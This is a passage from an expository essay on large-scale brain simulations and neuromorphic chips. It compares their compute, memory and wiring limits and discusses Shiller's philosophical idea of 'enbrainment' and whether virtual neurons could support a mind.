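Simulations of the human brain are much larger and much cruder. Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. Each simulated second took 578 seconds. In a test of a reflex eye movement, one type of simulated neuron fired 50 to 80 times per second, within the range of 20 to 100 found in various animals. The match is only weak evidence that the simulation is accurate, because that range is so wide.

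*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) mentions another run on the K computer, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, which took 2,482 seconds per simulated second. It had far fewer neurons than the cerebellum model but twice as many synapses, and it ran four times more slowly. The two programs differed in other ways, but synapses usually account for most of the computation.

The Digital Twin Brain, by Lu and colleagues, has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. The team had no wiring diagram, because the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to map its connections is about a millionth of the whole. They used brain scans to estimate the connections between blocks of tissue 3 millimetres across, then tuned the model to match a volunteer's scans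 during a visual task. The simulated and measured signals correlated at 0.75 across the cortex. Each signal averages over a huge number of neurons, so a good match is little evidence that individual simulated neurons affect one another as real ones do.

Memory also limits this model. Each of its processors holds about 3.4 billion synapses in 16 gigabytes of memory, which leaves less than five bytes per synapse. The model has at most half as many synapses as a real brain, which is estimated to have between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. *CerebroSim* describes a simulator that reaches the scale of 100 trillion synapses, the bottom of this range, on the LineShine supercomputer.

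More processing power alone will not solve the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak speed of processors has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of connections between chips has grown by a factor of only 1.4. One remedy is to update a synapse only when a spike arrives. Programs commonly update everything 10,000 times per simulated second, but many human neurons fire only once or a few times per second at rest, so this remedy could remove well over 99% of synaptic updates.

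The main obstacle to simulating the worm and the fly is missing data, while for the human brain it is both missing data and the amount of computation required. No simulation has yet failed in a way that points to a limit of silicon, but such a failure would currently be hard to recognise because every model also leaves out chemistry that might matter.

### A thousand neurons on one core

A successful simulation would still leave open whether the hardware running it was organised like a brain. To see what the hardware does, suppose one processor core simulates 1,000 neurons, each with a voltage v that leaks away over about 20 milliseconds. Every tenth of a millisecond, the core applies the rule

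v → 0.995v + input

to each neuron. It copies the first neuron's voltage from memory, multiplies it by 0.995, adds the input that has arrived since the last update, and checks whether the result has reached the threshold. If it has, the core records a spike and resets the voltage. It writes the new value back to memory and does the same for the second neuron, using the same multiplier and the same adder. After the thousandth neuron, it goes through the recorded spikes, looks up the targets of each, and adds the right amounts to their inputs for the next round.

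To keep up with real time, the core can spend only 100 nanoseconds on each neuron. The transistors that store a neuron's voltage therefore spend 99.9% of the time just holding it. The hardware updates the neurons one by one, even though they all change at the same time in the model.

On an analogue chip, each neuron can have its own circuit, so the neurons can all run at the same time and no processor has to fetch their voltages from memory. A capacitor holds the neuron's voltage. Its charge leaks away through a transistor while currents from the synapses add to it. When the voltage reaches the threshold, another small circuit produces a spike.

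There are many degrees of sharing between these extremes. Fugaku has 48 main cores per node, so the mouse simulation averaged about 1.3 neurons per core. At the level of whole neurons, this is close to giving each neuron its own hardware. Inside each core, though, the same few circuits computed all of a neuron's compartments and ion channels in turn.

### Brain-like chips

Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is one of the largest neuromorphic systems, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Its 1,152 chips have about 140,000 cores in total, so each core handles roughly 8,000 neurons. Each core uses the same circuits for its neurons in turn, as in other digital neuromorphic chips.

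Each chip in SpiNNaker2, a system from the universities of Dresden and Manchester, has 152 small processors of the kind found in simple electronic devices. About 1,000 neurons can share a processor, which simulates them with an ordinary program. The developers designed the largest version for around 5 million processors and 5 billion neurons. Because the neurons are software, a researcher can give them new properties, such as a response to nitric oxide, without changing the chip.

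BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, has 512 analogue neuron circuits per chip and 256 synapse circuits for each neuron. The circuits run about 1,000 times faster than living neurons. The synapses still share some hardware, because two small digital processors on each chip apply the learning rules to many synapses in turn.

Memristive chips give each connection its own component. In 2022 Weier Wan and colleagues described NeuRRAM, a chip with 48 grids of 256 by 256 memristors. A voltage on a row drives a current through each memristor in proportion to the connection strength it stores, and each column wire adds up its currents. Each grid can therefore perform 65,536 multiplications at once. So far the chip has run conventional artificial neural networks, for tasks such as recognising images, rather than models of living neurons.

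| System | Neurons sharing one core or circuit | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Twin Brain | About 6 million per graphics processor | About 560 |
| Hala Point | About 8,000 | About 110 |
| SpiNNaker2 | About 1,000 | Depends on the program |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | About 1.3 | About 2,900 |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 1 | Up to 256 |
| Human neocortex | 1 | About 10,000 |

The last column shows how far these systems are from the cortex. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, Hala Point would have room for only about 13 million neurons. Matching the 164 trillion synapses of the human neocortex would take nearly 1,300 systems of this size, each about as big as a microwave oven. That would be expensive but doesn't look physically impossible.

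Wiring is a harder problem. A neuron's output fibre branches through three dimensions to reach thousands of targets, but a chip has only a few thin layers of metal for its wires. Large neuromorphic systems therefore send each spike as a small packet of data containing the address of the neuron that fired. Routers pass the packet along shared links, and a table at the other end determines which neurons receive it. A link that carries 100 million packets per second could in theory handle 25 million neurons that each fire four times per second.

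Sharing links in this way adds causal connections that the brain does not have. When many neurons fire at once, packets wait, and some systems discard those that wait too long. One group of neurons can then delay or block signals from another group, even though the model contains no connection between them. Engineers can make this rare by adding capacity. Brains have different indirect influences, such as electric fields and blood flow.

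Chirimuuta adds that all these designs resemble brains only if we ignore chemical signalling and treat spikes as the whole of neural processing. SpiNNaker2's programs could include more chemistry, but its neurons would still take turns on shared processors. BrainScaleS-2 gives each neuron its own circuit, but engineers would need new circuits to represent more of a neuron's chemistry. No current system combines a brain's physical layout with much of its chemistry.

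### Enbrainment

Some philosophers think it matters whether a mind's parts have their own hardware. In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, Shiller (2026) calls a system enbrained to the degree that it meets three conditions. The same physical components must perform the same parts of the algorithm from moment to moment, no component may perform many radically different functions, and the components must be dedicated to that one system throughout its life.

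A chip built only to mine Bitcoin is highly enbrained, because each circuit always performs the same step of the same calculation. An online service that generates random numbers from radio noise meets the first two conditions but not the third, because its receivers serve thousands of unrelated users. Brains are fairly enbrained, since the visual cortex processes vision for years and for only one person. But some regions seem to contribute to many functions, and functions can move as the brain changes, so Shiller does not claim that brains are fully enbrained.

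Conventional computers do badly on all three conditions. A program's parts share a processor and move around in memory, and one graphics processor may handle requests from dozens of people at once. Shiller expects large data centres to stay this way, because shared hardware can be kept busy. He thinks enbrained chips make more sense in robots, which need to respond quickly using little power and have only one body to control.

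Neuromorphic chips are harder to classify. A core in Hala Point updates thousands of neurons, which could count as thousands of functions or as one function performed thousands of times. If the important parts of a mind are large ones, such as vision and memory, engineers could give each its own set of cores, and the system would be quite enbrained even though the neurons in each core share hardware. Shiller acknowledges that the answer depends on how we divide the mind's functions.

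He gives three reasons why enbrainment might matter. It would help exclude Putnam's rock. It also fits a version of functionalism that Shiller calls systems-first, on which a mind's parts must be real things in their own right before we ask how they relate to one another. Finally, some philosophers, including Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne, think a person survives only as long as their capacity for consciousness does. If that capacity belongs to particular physical parts, it is unclear what would survive in a computer that keeps changing which parts it uses.

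The first reason is weaker than the others because a conventional computer running a brain model can pass Chalmers' test, which already excludes the rock.

### Whether virtual parts are enough

The alternative, which Shiller calls patterns-first functionalism, is that a mind exists wherever the right pattern of relations exists, even if its parts are virtual. A virtual neuron is a set of stored values that the program treats as one unit. As with the simulated thermostat, changing one value really changes others. Chalmers has similarly argued that virtual objects are real objects, made of data, with real effects.

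A variation on the mouse simulation makes this view more plausible. Suppose a computer runs a brain model with one neuron on each core. Between two updates, the operating system swaps the neurons on two of the cores, along with their stored values and connections. The swap doesn't change any later voltage in the model. If the computer swaps all its neurons after every update, it is no longer enbrained, but the model behaves exactly as before. Someone who thinks enbrainment is necessary for consciousness must say that the swapping could remove an experience without changing anything the simulated person thinks or says.

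This is uncomfortable for defenders of enbrainment, but like the neuron-replacement arguments, it rests on plausibility and does not refute the view. They can say that the swaps do change something physical, because an operating system now helps determine which components affect which others, and no brain contains anything like it. A patterns-first functionalist will answer that the operating system is part of the machinery underneath the mind, like the molecules that carry proteins around a neuron.

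Engineers could avoid this dispute by building silicon hardware whose physical parts have the same causal organisation as a brain. Nothing about silicon prevents this, although the wiring would be very difficult at the scale of a human cortex.
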